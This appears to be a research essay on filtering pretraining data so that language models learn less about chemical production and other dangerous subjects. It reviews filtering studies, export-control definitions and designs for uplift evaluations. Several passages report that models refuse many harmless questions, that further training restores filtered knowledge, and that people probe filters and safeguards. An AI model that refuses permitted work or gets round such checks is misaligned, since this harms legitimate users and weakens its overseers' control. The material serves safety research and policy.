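Export controls do little to stop developers from training models on public engineering text, but developers can leave some of it out. Experiments on small models show that filtering can greatly reduce what a model learns about a broad subject such as medicine. None of these experiments tried to remove process engineering, which is probably harder to separate from knowledge that people want a model to keep.

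### How filtering works

Suppose a developer wanted to keep knowledge of soap-making out of a model. It would first define the unwanted material, which might include recipes and factory guides but not shampoo adverts. It would then train a classifier, a smaller program that scores how well each document fits that definition. The developer would choose a cut-off, remove every document that scored above it and train the model on the rest. To measure the effect, it would train an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered data and test both models on the same questions, some about soap and some about subjects it wanted to keep, such as general chemistry.

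A soap document that the classifier misses is a false negative, and an unrelated document that it flags is a false positive. Suppose 1,000 documents in a million are about making soap, and the classifier catches 98% of those but also flags 1% of the rest.

| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| About making soap | 980 | 20 (false negatives) |
| About something else | 9,990 (false positives) | 989,010 |

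About ten in eleven of the removed documents have nothing to do with making soap, even with error rates this low, because there is so much more text about everything else. A higher cut-off would keep many of these documents but also let more soap documents through.

Even twenty missed documents may matter, because filtering can be sensitive to small leaks. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish ones. When a small share of the Spanish stories got through, the models' Spanish improved quickly.

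A developer may also discover only at the end of a long training run that a filter has failed, and may then have to start again (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

### Anthropic's experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's attempt to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The team tried six ways of scoring documents. It had no reliably labelled documents with which to compare these methods, so it asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write harmful and harmless examples.

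The team graded classifiers by their F1 score, which combines the share of unwanted documents a classifier catches with the share of flagged documents that are unwanted, and has a maximum of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of the unwanted material, scored highest at 0.96, but running it on the whole dataset would have cost too much. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94.

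Models trained on data filtered by the two classifiers combined did slightly better on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered data, even though those scores suggested the combined filter should work well. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real documents differ from the synthetic ones they used for grading. Since a classifier that scores well may not filter well, the team chose the smaller classifier alone.

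They then trained pairs of models on the same number of documents, one model on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. The harmful questions came from WMDP, the multiple-choice test whose chemistry part Reflection used. Filtering at the chosen cut-off reduced accuracy on these questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Scores for general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and prose did not fall significantly.

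Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, although the score fell by only 2.9 percentage points. The 33% refers to the margin above the 25% that random guessing would score:

Unfiltered model: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points

Filtered model: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points

Reduction: (8.7 − 5.8) ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

This is a reasonable way to measure the change, but the unfiltered model did poorly to begin with. After correcting for lucky guesses, it could answer about 12% of the questions and the filtered model about 8%, a far smaller share than the models in Reflection's report could answer in chemistry. Anthropic's experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much filtering would affect a model that would otherwise do well on the subject. Chen and colleagues also didn't publish a separate result for chemistry.

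### Deep Ignorance

Researchers at EleutherAI, a group that publishes its models, and the UK's AI Security Institute achieved a much larger effect in biology. For *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after removing text related to biological threats.

The filter had two stages. A keyword search passed about 92% of documents without further checks, and a classifier could then review the rest. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search flagged, 8.4% of documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in a shorter final part. A milder version used the classifier in the final part and removed 5% of documents there. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

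O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, far above chance, so the team first dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge or common sense. The flaw may have affected Anthropic's experiment too, because some of its model's 8.7-point margin could have come from test-taking tricks, which filtering would not remove.

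Shilov and colleagues report that the filter caught 98% of the target material, but only 44% of what it flagged was on target. O'Brien and colleagues had chosen to remove too much rather than too little, and they expect better classifiers to remove less off-target text.

Filtering matters most for models that anyone can download, because users can switch off external safeguards and train the model further. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining on the removed subject as models with safeguards added after training. This durability may depend on the type of model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that filtering was moderately effective for protein models, but modest further training restored the lost ability.

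O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtering did not stop the models from using information supplied in the prompt. They prepared 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well, even though they had never learned the subject.

### Removing words instead of documents

A developer who filters whole documents must either discard a long document because of one unwanted paragraph or keep that paragraph in the training data. Even short passages can teach a model something. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned some French from phrases scattered through them. They therefore tried filtering individual tokens.

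The researchers tried to remove a model's knowledge of medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving its knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. Their classifier used the words on both sides of each token to identify medical content, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. In one version, they replaced medical tokens with a placeholder. In another, they left these tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them.

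Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering individual tokens reduced knowledge of biology less than filtering whole documents. When placeholders replaced the filtered tokens, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation.

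A 7,000-fold difference in computation can reflect a modest difference in medical knowledge, because each further improvement in predicting text takes much more computation than the last. Exam results are easier to interpret. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology.

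Small errors in the labels made filtering much less effective. Rathi and Radford could compensate by removing more text, but this also reduced performance on subjects they wanted to keep.

In this experiment, after the same refusal training, the model trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it did not become noticeably more likely to refuse other requests. This result goes against another concern about filtering, that a model might fail to refuse requests about a subject it had never learned because it might not recognise them.

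### Why process engineering may be harder to remove

Medicine has a large vocabulary of its own, which helps a classifier find medical text. Process engineering has specialist terms too, but they don't indicate what a plant is for.

Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for narrower scientific topics. They also cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, a model OpenAI released for download. A developer could probably remove most process engineering text by treating it as one field, but the model would then be less useful to people who make paint, medicine or food. Nearly everyone with a reason to ask about process engineering does that kind of work. If the developer removed only text about producing toxic chemicals, the model could still learn the general methods from the remaining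 text.

A model could also infer some of the missing facts. Anyone who knows how area and volume change with size can work out why a large fermenter needs extra cooling, without having read a brewing manual. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless training data. Rathi and Radford note that their method removes text containing medical knowledge, but would leave in text that contains none and might still improve a model's medical ability.

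Filtering could be more effective at keeping a model from learning rare details, such as measurements from a particular plant, because a model cannot derive those from general principles. But companies keep most such details private, so a filter has less of this material to remove.

### The case against relying on filtering

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, later explained in a post on X why the company had decided that filtering was a poor fit for chemical and biological weapons. He acknowledged filtering's main attraction, which is that nobody can extract information a model never learned, whether through deceptive prompts or from a stolen copy.

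Wei gave three reasons against filtering training data. Removing only text directly about these weapons had a fairly small effect on what the models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results, and would probably have worked only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Models also increasingly look things up with search engines and other tools, so they depend less on what they learned in training. Anthropic tried filtering the material that models looked up too, but did not think this gave enough protection. It preferred to screen users' requests and the model's answers with classifiers, which it can update when someone finds a new way past them.

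A *Deep Ignorance* researcher, speaking personally, welcomed Wei's account but wanted more evidence. Wei had not explained how carefully Anthropic built its filters, how much related knowledge the models lost, or whether the team had replaced the removed text with harmless text on related subjects. The researcher had found replacement important. *Deep Ignorance* replaced the flagged documents with general biology, and its models kept most of their ordinary biology knowledge while scoring close to chance on the dangerous questions.

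This is good evidence that filtering need not ruin a model for science, at least at the level of a college biology test. It is weaker evidence for professional work, because a chemist developing a medicine needs knowledge well beyond the college level, where the overlap with dangerous knowledge is greatest.

The researcher also proposed giving most users a filtered model and giving registered scientists a second version trained on the removed material. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that a developer could add this knowledge back without retraining the model from scratch, so the second version could cost less than the first.

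The objection about search tools is harder to answer, because a filtered model with a good search engine could still be a capable assistant. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a model can look something up, so can the person using it, which limits the uplift the model can give. But a person may not know what to search for or understand what they find, and the experiments with flowsheet software described earlier showed how much supplied reference material can improve a model's engineering.

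Even with filtering, a developer needs another safeguard to stop a model from looking up dangerous material. Critics can argue that filtering is unnecessary if that safeguard works, but this assumes that the safeguard rarely fails and that the developer controls how people use the model, which is not true once they can download it. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering could also make monitoring more reliable, because a model that doesn't already know a subject has to write out more of its reasoning, which gives a monitoring system more to detect.

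### Do larger models fill in the gaps?

In experiments so far, filtering has set larger models back more than smaller ones, although a more capable model might seem better able to work out what the filter removed or learn it from the few documents that got through. Rathi and Radford's filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as model size increased. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

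Roland and colleagues suggest an explanation. A small model learns mostly general patterns of language, which it can pick up from any text. A larger one also learns the details of each subject, which it can't get from documents the developer has removed.

However, Roland and colleagues caution that these comparisons are relative. A larger filtered model is further behind its unfiltered counterpart, but it still knows more about the removed subject than a smaller filtered model does. A developer worried about uplift should care more about what the model can do than how far it lags behind a model that nobody will use. Filtering may slow the growth of a dangerous ability without keeping it below any particular level.

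*DETER* (2026) describes a method that trains a model against an unwanted subject, again with medicine as the stand-in. It suggests that filtering may become more important as models grow, because a large model might have enough capacity to learn the subject from ordinary training despite the suppression. The largest model tested had only about a billion parameters, so this is more a prediction than a finding.

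### Knowledge that a developer can switch off

Filtering produces a model with a fixed set of knowledge, so a company that wants one version for vetted laboratories and another for everyone else has to train both. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* presents GRAM, an alternative developed with the company AE Studio that aims to provide many versions for roughly the cost of training one.

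GRAM adds a small compartment to a model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on text about viruses, for example, what it learns is stored mainly in the virology compartment. The developer can later delete that compartment or keep it for trusted users. With four compartments, there are 16 combinations of kept and deleted compartments.

Roland and colleagues tested this on a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Deleting a compartment removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering would have, and general performance stayed close to normal. Training a separate filtered model for each of five possible combinations of subjects took five times as much computation.

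GRAM had a clear advantage over filtering when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed half the labels and measured how well each model predicted text on the subjects it was supposed to lack. The filtered model did as well as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through training, while the GRAM model, with the compartments deleted, did only as well as one 60% of the way through. Their explanation is that once a compartment starts to specialise in a subject, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject.

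This could be useful for process engineering, where many documents would be hard to label. But Roland and colleagues removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of document, such as a brewing article that explains heat removal especially well. They say they need to study such errors.

Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. The tests measured how well models predict text, not how well they help someone complete a task, and none of the four subjects was chemistry. Anthropic also warns that some dual-use abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

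Even if process engineering could have its own compartment, the developer would still have to decide who gets access. Advanced virology has relatively few users, many of them in institutions that a company can check. Process engineering is useful to students, small manufacturers, equipment suppliers and people planning breweries, so switching it off by default would inconvenience far more people, and vetting them would take much more work.

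## Could export-control definitions decide what to filter?

Before a developer can train a classifier, somebody has to define what it should remove. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that exact boundaries are hard to draw and used an existing biology test as their target instead. Export controls offer a definition of sensitive technical information that governments already use.

Applying that definition to training data is an inference from the law, and the nearest published proposals are about biology. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) recommends removing a very small set of high-risk topics from training data, and it tags some of its test questions using official lists of dangerous organisms and toxins, including the Australia Group's. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts pathogen data into five tiers, with no restrictions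 on the lowest, which holds the vast majority of biological data. Neither paper suggests filtering by the legal definition of "technology".

### What the definitions offer

Export-control definitions are public, so if a developer filtered by them, outsiders would at least know what it was trying to remove. When O'Brien and colleagues looked at leading developers in 2025, several had mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result.

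A definition from outside the company might also limit abuse of the filter. *Position* (2026), a paper on how safety methods can serve censors, warns that data filtering can be used to suppress chosen information. A company that has tied its filter to an export-control list can't easily extend the filter to subjects it finds embarrassing. But governments write the lists and can add to them, so an export-control definition protects people better from companies than from governments.

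Many countries share export-control lists. In its 2025 control list, the UK government prints a code letter under each entry that comes from an international agreement, such as A for the Australia Group and C for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Developers in London and Washington could therefore start from the same entries, but they might apply them differently. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and security, notes that how the shared rules apply to AI training data is often unclear, and recommends that states explain how they interpret the word "required".

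The definitions also follow the stages of industrial work, from design and pilot production to manufacture and repair. Developers' own frameworks contain little about scale-up, which a filter or set of labels organised by stage would cover. Large manufacturers already employ compliance staff who classify technical information in this way, and a developer could hire some of them.

The best reason to use export-control definitions is their "required" test, which covers only information "peculiarly responsible" for a controlled characteristic. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that keyword rules can't separate dangerous knowledge from harmless knowledge because the two share vocabulary and concepts. A keyword filter aimed at the imaginary fast soap press would remove every page that mentioned the press, including the cleaning instructions, while someone applying the "required" test would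 remove only the pages on timing the feed at high speed.

The test can still filter out text that ordinary engineers use, because BIS adds that different products can share "required" technology. If a chocolate factory used the same feed mechanism as the soap press, the pages on timing would still be "required" for the soap press, and the filter would remove them for chocolate makers too.

### Most public text is exempt

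US export rules exclude most published information, so a filter that applied them literally would remove very little from public web pages. The exceptions that eCFR lists are for some encryption software and gun files, which have nothing to do with chemistry. The filter would have more effect on private data, such as confidential manuals that a manufacturer gave a developer for training, because those could contain controlled technology.

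A developer could ignore the exemption when filtering. The exemption is meant to avoid restricting what people can read and say, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects it to the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. Leaving a textbook out of training data does not stop anyone from reading it, so a developer that ignored the exemption voluntarily would not raise the same objection, although a government that ordered it to do so might face a constitutional challenge.

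The exemption exists partly because restricting widely available information may achieve nothing, and this reason does apply to filtering. Stewart (2024), in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production*, considered a model that breaks a production process into steps and lists the materials and expertise required. He thought this information was probably already in books and online, and that preventing models from giving it would be disproportionate in most cases. He was more concerned about models that help someone solve a specific problem or write simulation code. Models have become much better at both since 2024, so the source text is only one part of the problem.

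### A classifier sees only the text

Export lawyers start with a specific item, such as a press. They know what makes it controlled, and they can ask the engineer who wrote its manual. A classifier has only the text on the page, which may describe how to cool a tank without identifying what is in it.

Human experts could research the missing context, but not for a whole dataset. Just Security estimates that deciding whether information is controlled typically takes hours of expert work. At even one hour per document, a million documents would take one expert about 500 years of full-time work. A developer would have to pay experts to label a sample, then train a classifier on their labels. The classifier would only estimate what an export lawyer might decide, so the developer could no longer claim the precision of the legal test.

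Export-control definitions are harder to use as a filter because BIS has never defined "peculiarly responsible", the wording of the test. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that data rules should leave little room for subjective decisions, and they criticise an existing US policy that has scientists judge what is "reasonably anticipated" to result from an experiment. Their own tiers use the same phrase, covering data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things, but they call the tiers preliminary and want technical documents that turn them into objective rules. "Peculiarly responsible" would need similar documents.

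The legal test would probably work better on datasets assembled for a specific purpose. Brockmann observes that selecting, labelling and structuring data tends to reveal what its makers want the model to do. An export lawyer could learn a good deal about that purpose from the contents list of a specialised chemical engineering corpus, but a general web crawl has no such purpose to examine.

### Training data has no recipient

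Whether an export needs a licence often depends on who receives it. Just Security gives the example of sending the same information to three people. Sending it to a Canadian in Canada may require no licence, sending it to a South African in the United States may come under the "deemed export" rules, and the law may forbid sending it to a Russian in Russia. A developer training a model doesn't yet know who will use it.

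CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the catch-all rules, which can cover general engineering help, depend on what the exporter knows about the intended use. But a brewing textbook in a dataset has no customer, so nobody can say whether its use is suspicious.

A developer could justify removing almost anything by assuming the worst possible reader for every document. If it instead used only the lists and ignored recipients and purposes, it would leave out the part of the law that best fits scale-up. Rules about recipients are more useful for deciding who gets access to a finished model. Marshall and colleagues, for example, propose opening their middle tier of biological knowledge to verified scientists working under institutional oversight. Stewart also suggests letting selected groups use an unmoderated model, although he notes that export controls might then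 require restrictions by nationality.

### Harmless documents can add up

In BIS's example, a manufacturer needs technologies A, B, C, D and E to make a controlled 400 MHz product, but only D and E count as "required". A filter built on that test would remove documents about D and E and keep those about A, B and C, even if every document were labelled correctly.

That makes sense if A, B and C are common knowledge and the buyer lacks only the last two. In chemical production, however, a trained chemist may already know what is specific to the product but lack the ordinary engineering needed to make more of it. The filter would remove only what that person already knows. The "required" test is attractive because it leaves general engineering alone, but this is also the main reason to doubt that it would reduce uplift in scale-up.

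Extending the filter to every document that might contribute to a dangerous combination would cover most of process engineering. A method for cooling a large tank, for example, could contribute to many combinations, most of them useful. It seems more practical to look for dangerous combinations in the model's answers, where the information is combined and the user's request is visible. The law on technical assistance, which covers advice as well as documents, is a closer match for that task.

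### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer has a million engineering documents, of which 100 are of concern. Its filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones for process engineering.

Documents of concern removed: 90% of 100 = 90

Harmless documents removed: 1% of 999,900 ≈ 10,000

Documents of concern that remain: 100 − 90 = 10

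Only about one in 112 removed documents is of concern. In the earlier soap-making example, the share was about one in eleven, mainly because the unwanted text was ten times as common. The filter could wrongly flag no more than about one in 11,000 harmless documents if at least half of the removed documents were to be of concern.

A classifier is most likely to wrongly flag harmless text that resembles its target, so losing 10,000 documents out of a million could remove a large share of one specialism's text. If half of the wrongly flagged documents came from a specialism with 20,000 documents in the dataset, that specialism would lose a quarter of its text. O'Brien and colleagues removed more than 8% of their documents and found no loss of general ability, but a test of general knowledge might not detect a loss within one specialism.

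Marshall and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested which questions 52 models refused, though they did not filter any training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the questions the team thought a model should refuse for general users. It answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, while most models answered more than 98%. The harmless questions it refused were mostly on subjects close to the dangerous ones.

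Human reviewers could restore many of the harmless documents. Checking about 10,000 flagged documents at an hour each would take roughly five years of full-time work, so a small team could finish in a year. This would be impractical for a full training set. O'Brien and colleagues note that modern training sets contain at least hundreds of millions of documents, and wrongly flagging 1% of 100 million would leave a million to check.

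### Three possible policies

A developer could apply the legal definitions literally, use their categories but drop the exemption for published information, or set the definitions aside and filter only material specific to weapons.

| Policy | What stays in the training data | What legitimate engineers lose | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the law literally | Nearly all public text | Almost nothing, except help based on confidential documents | Public text gives little uplift beyond a search engine, and private documents give much more |
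| Borrow the categories, drop the exemption | General methods and text about unlisted items, if the classifier works well | Public knowledge about listed chemicals and equipment with ordinary uses | Removing this text makes people measurably worse at a harmless production task, and ordinary users lose little |
| Filter only weapons-specific material | Process engineering, including text about dual-use products | Little, if false flags are rare; people who work on protection and disarmament lose more | A classifier can separate this text, and removing it reduces what people can do |

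The literal policy is inferred from the regulations. It takes little effort, and a developer that trains on companies' private documents has good reason to check them anyway. As a filter for scraped text, it would do almost nothing. Someone who agrees with Stewart that most general production advice adds little might accept this limitation, but would still need other safeguards against a model that solves specific problems.

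Using the export-control categories without the exemption is also an inference, although the gun-file rule provides a narrow precedent. A machine does most of the skilled work once it has a gun file, but a reader of a chapter on plant design still has a great deal to do, so it is hard to justify treating the two alike. Brockmann warns that export controls could not cover all transfers of widely applicable training data without seriously disrupting trade and AI development. His warning concerns licences, but a broad filter would create a related problem for engineers who work with listed items for ordinary reasons. Nobody has published a comparison of models trained with and without this text, which could justify creating that problem.

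The weapons-specific policy has the most published support. Marshall and colleagues recommend it for the narrowest of their three tiers and suggest that a similar structure may suit chemistry. Extending it to chemical production is an inference. Their experiment also measured refusals, so it doesn't show that the filtering they recommend would work. Earlier evidence suggests that filtering works less well for narrow topics than for whole fields.

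A filter with a narrow target can also remove a lot of useful text. With the error rates in the worked example, a filter would remove about 10,000 harmless documents whether it was looking for 100 documents or 1,000. Unlike the broad policy, which removes useful text mainly by design, the narrow one removes it mainly by mistake, so a developer can reduce the loss with a better classifier or more reviewers.

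For now, the weapons-specific policy is the easiest of the three to defend, because it could do little harm to engineers' work even if its benefit is small. But it leaves process engineering in the training data, so it would do very little to stop a trained chemist from using a model to plan larger production. Only the second policy is meant to address that risk, and it has the least evidence supporting it.

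*Mark, Don't Erase* proposes that, instead of removing text, developers place a marker in front of dangerous sentences during further training, so that the model learns the material but refuses to answer dangerous questions about it. This could preserve more knowledge for legitimate users, but someone would still have to decide which sentences to mark.

### Who should hold the detailed criteria?

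The export-control categories are public, but a working filter also needs examples, labels and a cut-off score. Together these would reveal what experts consider most sensitive. Publishing a precise list could therefore help people trying to make chemical weapons, even if every document on it was already available.

Researchers have dealt with this by publishing their methods and withholding some details. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code but not the documents they had filtered out. According to Just Security, the Law Reform Institute did not disclose which categories of military equipment it had tested, to avoid giving people a way round the rules. Marshall and colleagues share their data on request with organisations that have a record in AI safety research. They also withheld the name of one theme on which most of the models they tested answered every question.

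Complete secrecy about filters would be a mistake. Most developers had missed the same gap until an outside team found it. Outsiders who can't examine a company's filter can't report what it misses or which harmless subjects it damages. Marshall and colleagues want developers to agree on a minimum standard, but caution that a uniform approach could give every model the same blind spots.

*Position* describes another danger of filtering a public dataset. Other companies may train on the filtered data without knowing what is missing, so one developer's undisclosed decision can affect many models.

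Bloomfield and colleagues offer the most developed proposal for oversight, though it covers only newly created pathogen data. They want an independent board of experts to write clear rules, with guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal to a neutral body. They base this partly on the US National Institutes of Health, where committees can take months to decide who may use genetic data and their decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal. The rules would have to be public so that scientists could follow them. The details of a filter for engineering text could stay private, because it would work without textbook writers doing anything.

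One reasonable arrangement, inferred from these proposals, would be for a developer to publish the legal categories it uses, its reasons, the share of text it removes and its measured error rates. A small group that included outside reviewers would keep the examples and cut-offs. Neither a company nor a government should hold these alone, because a company has a commercial interest in the outcome and a government could use the filter for censorship.

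If anyone could use the appeals process to learn whether the filter would remove a document, someone could submit thousands of documents and work out the criteria. Reviewers could avoid this by accepting appeals only from identified publishers or professional bodies and by reporting results for whole subjects instead of single documents.

Keeping the criteria private could also bring them under export controls. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, explain that a company's confidential test results generally don't count as published, so sharing controlled information from them with a foreign colleague can require a licence, even inside the United States. The same would presumably apply to confidential filter examples that contained controlled technology. A licence can take a month or more. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White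 House for a general authorisation for its weapons-related safety testing, including chemical tests. A developer that wanted British or Canadian experts to check its filter might need similar permission.

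## How could an evaluation measure help with production at scale?

To justify filtering out engineering text, a developer needs evidence that the text helps people produce chemicals in quantity. None of the tests described so far measures this separately. To measure it, researchers would have to decide which kinds of help to test, then find tasks that are safe to set.

### Stewart's questions

In February 2024, Stewart, who works at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, proposed five questions about what a model produces:

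1. Can the model produce anything relevant to making these weapons?

2. Does it add something new, such as tacit knowledge, or only repackage what is online?

3. Would it be proportionate to stop it?

4. Does the law, such as export controls, already forbid the output?

5. Could anyone enforce a restriction, given how many models people can download?

An evaluation can help answer the first two questions, while the rest are for lawyers and policymakers. Most tests of chemical knowledge address only the first question and not the second, which is about uplift.

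Stewart also listed five ways a model might assist production. His remarks about what models could do are now mostly of historical interest.

| Kind of help | Stewart's view in early 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming a process, including its steps, equipment and expertise | Probably already in books and online, so of little extra value | Models give fuller answers, but the Amazon study found no technical uplift in chemistry |
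| Technical assistance with a problem the user describes | Models could diagnose text logs, and might soon manage images and video | Developers now test models on images as well as text |
| Writing code to simulate a process | Likely to be one of the main areas of help | Models can set up and run simulations, with errors a novice may miss |
| Designing parts | Models appeared unable to produce working engineering designs | Claude Opus 5.5 drafted a preliminary design for an ammonia plant |
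| Sending parts to be manufactured | Not yet possible, but likely to follow once models could design things | Nobody has built anything from the ammonia design |

Stewart illustrated the limits of 2024 models with his cover picture, which an image generator had filled with gibberish text. He warned that such limits might disappear quickly as models improved, and many have since disappeared in simulation and design.

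Stewart's framework identifies what to test but not how, and Gupta and colleagues point out that he did not design a randomised trial with people. Technical assistance is particularly hard to test without human participants. In Stewart's example, someone cutting a metal part asks about flaws in its finish. A good answer depends on what that person can see and has already tried, and a written exam includes neither.

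### Biology comes first

Developers usually put chemistry and biology into one category but test mostly for biology. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a 2026 newsletter post, argues that biological tests can stand in for chemical ones only while a model's biological and chemical abilities rise together. If chemical ability rose faster, a developer watching the biological scores might not notice.

Recent reports support the complaint. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) has a chapter on chemical and biological risks, but its stated aim is to assess "two key capability domains in biology". The only chemistry questions it lists come from WMDP, the multiple-choice test. Reflection gave its model four tests of biological knowledge, two practical computer tasks in biology and a test of which biological requests the model refused. It also ran a small trial with people. For chemistry, the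 company published only a WMDP-Chem score, although it referred to an outside evaluation.

Amazon's (2026) evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite is a partial exception. Experts assembled images covering 105 chemicals, some dangerous, some safe and some disputed, and wrote prompts to test whether the model would answer the safe questions and refuse the dangerous ones. The evaluation does test chemistry, but it measures recognition and refusal rather than help with production.

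*Mind the Chemical Gap* accepts developers' reason for putting biology first, which is that pathogens can spread. Combining biology and chemistry also saves work, since they share many laboratory methods and the same software can test both. But neither reason suggests that a virology score predicts whether a model can help someone enlarge a chemical plant.

As part of its evidence, the post says that independent commentary on the OPCW's March 2026 report criticised the use of biology as a stand-in. The notes it cites date from November 2025, so they cannot be a response to that report.

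The post also criticises chemical benchmarks for testing only whether a model knows, reasons about or refuses to discuss dangerous chemistry. It calls for tests of whether models can help analysts find signs of a weapons programme in public records. Such tests would be useful to inspectors, but they would not measure uplift.

For scale-up, the reliance on recall is a bigger problem than the focus on biology. A model could be very good at scaling up processes and still score badly on a quiz about toxic compounds. Adding more dangerous chemicals to the quiz would not help, because most of the skill is not specific to any one chemical.

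### What regulations can contribute to a test

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) built the *SoSBench* test from terms that regulations and official standards treat as hazardous. A language model helped them turn these terms into 3,000 harmful requests, 500 in each of six subjects. Another model judged whether each answer broke a written safety policy. DeepSeek-R1 broke the policy on 84.9% of all requests and 83.4% of the chemistry requests. GPT-4.1 broke it on 50.3% of all requests and 31.4% of the chemistry requests.

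These figures provide little information about chemical weapons. Jiang and colleagues took their chemistry terms from a fire-safety standard and kept only substances with its highest ratings for both flammability and instability, so the chemistry section covers fires and explosions, not poisoning. A test based on a regulation leaves out any danger the regulation doesn't address.

The benchmark also measures whether a model gives a forbidden answer, not whether the answer would help anyone. A model that answered every request with confident nonsense could therefore look very dangerous, and a knowledgeable model that always refused would look safe. Models without a separate reasoning stage could write at most 512 tokens, about a page, which is far too short for a plant design. *SciHazard* (2026), a newer benchmark covering 12 disciplines, bases its questions on realistic misuse instead of isolated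 facts, but it also consists of written questions and answers.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) reports that experts removed any question they considered sensitive, and that two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question. Outside lawyers then helped assess whether publishing the benchmark would comply with US export controls on military and dual-use items.

WMDP divides making and using a chemical weapon into five stages, none of which is scale-up. It also describes attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, but leaves out chemistry because it was unclear whether the benefit would outweigh the damage to the models' general abilities. The same uncertainty applies to filtering process engineering text out of training data.

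A test could also be structured around the three stages in export-control law, which are development, production and use. Help at each stage can take the form of documents or technical assistance, which makes six kinds of help, shown here for a brewery.

| Stage | Help in a document | Help in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A design for a trial brewery | Working out why trial batches differ from home-brewed ones |
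| Production | A plan for building the full-sized brewery | Changing the plan when the building turns out to be too small |
| Use | An operating and maintenance manual | Finding a fault from what the brewer reports |

This arrangement is an inference from the law, and no published evaluation uses it. Separate scores would show where a model is useful. A model might write an excellent manual but be poor at finding faults, and an average of the two scores would hide the difference. Gupta and colleagues lost this detail when they gave laboratory production and scale-up a single rating.

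The legal categories do not indicate how difficult a task is or how much harm it could do, so testers would still need process engineers to set the difficulty and judge the results. Tests in the right-hand column would also cost more, because someone has to play the brewer and answer the model's questions.

### Matched models

The most direct test of what engineering text contributes would compare two otherwise identical models, one trained with it and one without. Nobody has yet published such a test. Researchers would replace the removed text with an equal amount of other technical writing, so that both models trained on the same amount of text. They would then turn both models into assistants in the same way.

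The researchers could then recruit chemists who have never worked in a plant and assign them at random to three groups. All the groups would have a search engine and the same amount of time. One group would have nothing else, one would also have the model trained without engineering text, and one would have the model trained with it. Invented results might look like this:

| Group | Share who complete the task |
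|---|---|
| Search engine only | 50% |
| Search engine and model trained without engineering text | 58% |
| Search engine and model trained with engineering text | 60% |

Here the ordinary model gives ten percentage points of uplift, but only two of them come from the engineering text, so filtering out that text would remove a fifth of the uplift. If the middle group had instead scored 51%, filtering would remove nearly all of it. An ordinary uplift study compares only the top and bottom rows, so it would give the same result in both cases.

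The researchers should also test the models without human participants, once from memory alone and once with a library of engineering references. If the filtered model performed as well as the unfiltered one with the library, as the earlier results with supplied reference material suggest it might, filtering would offer little protection.

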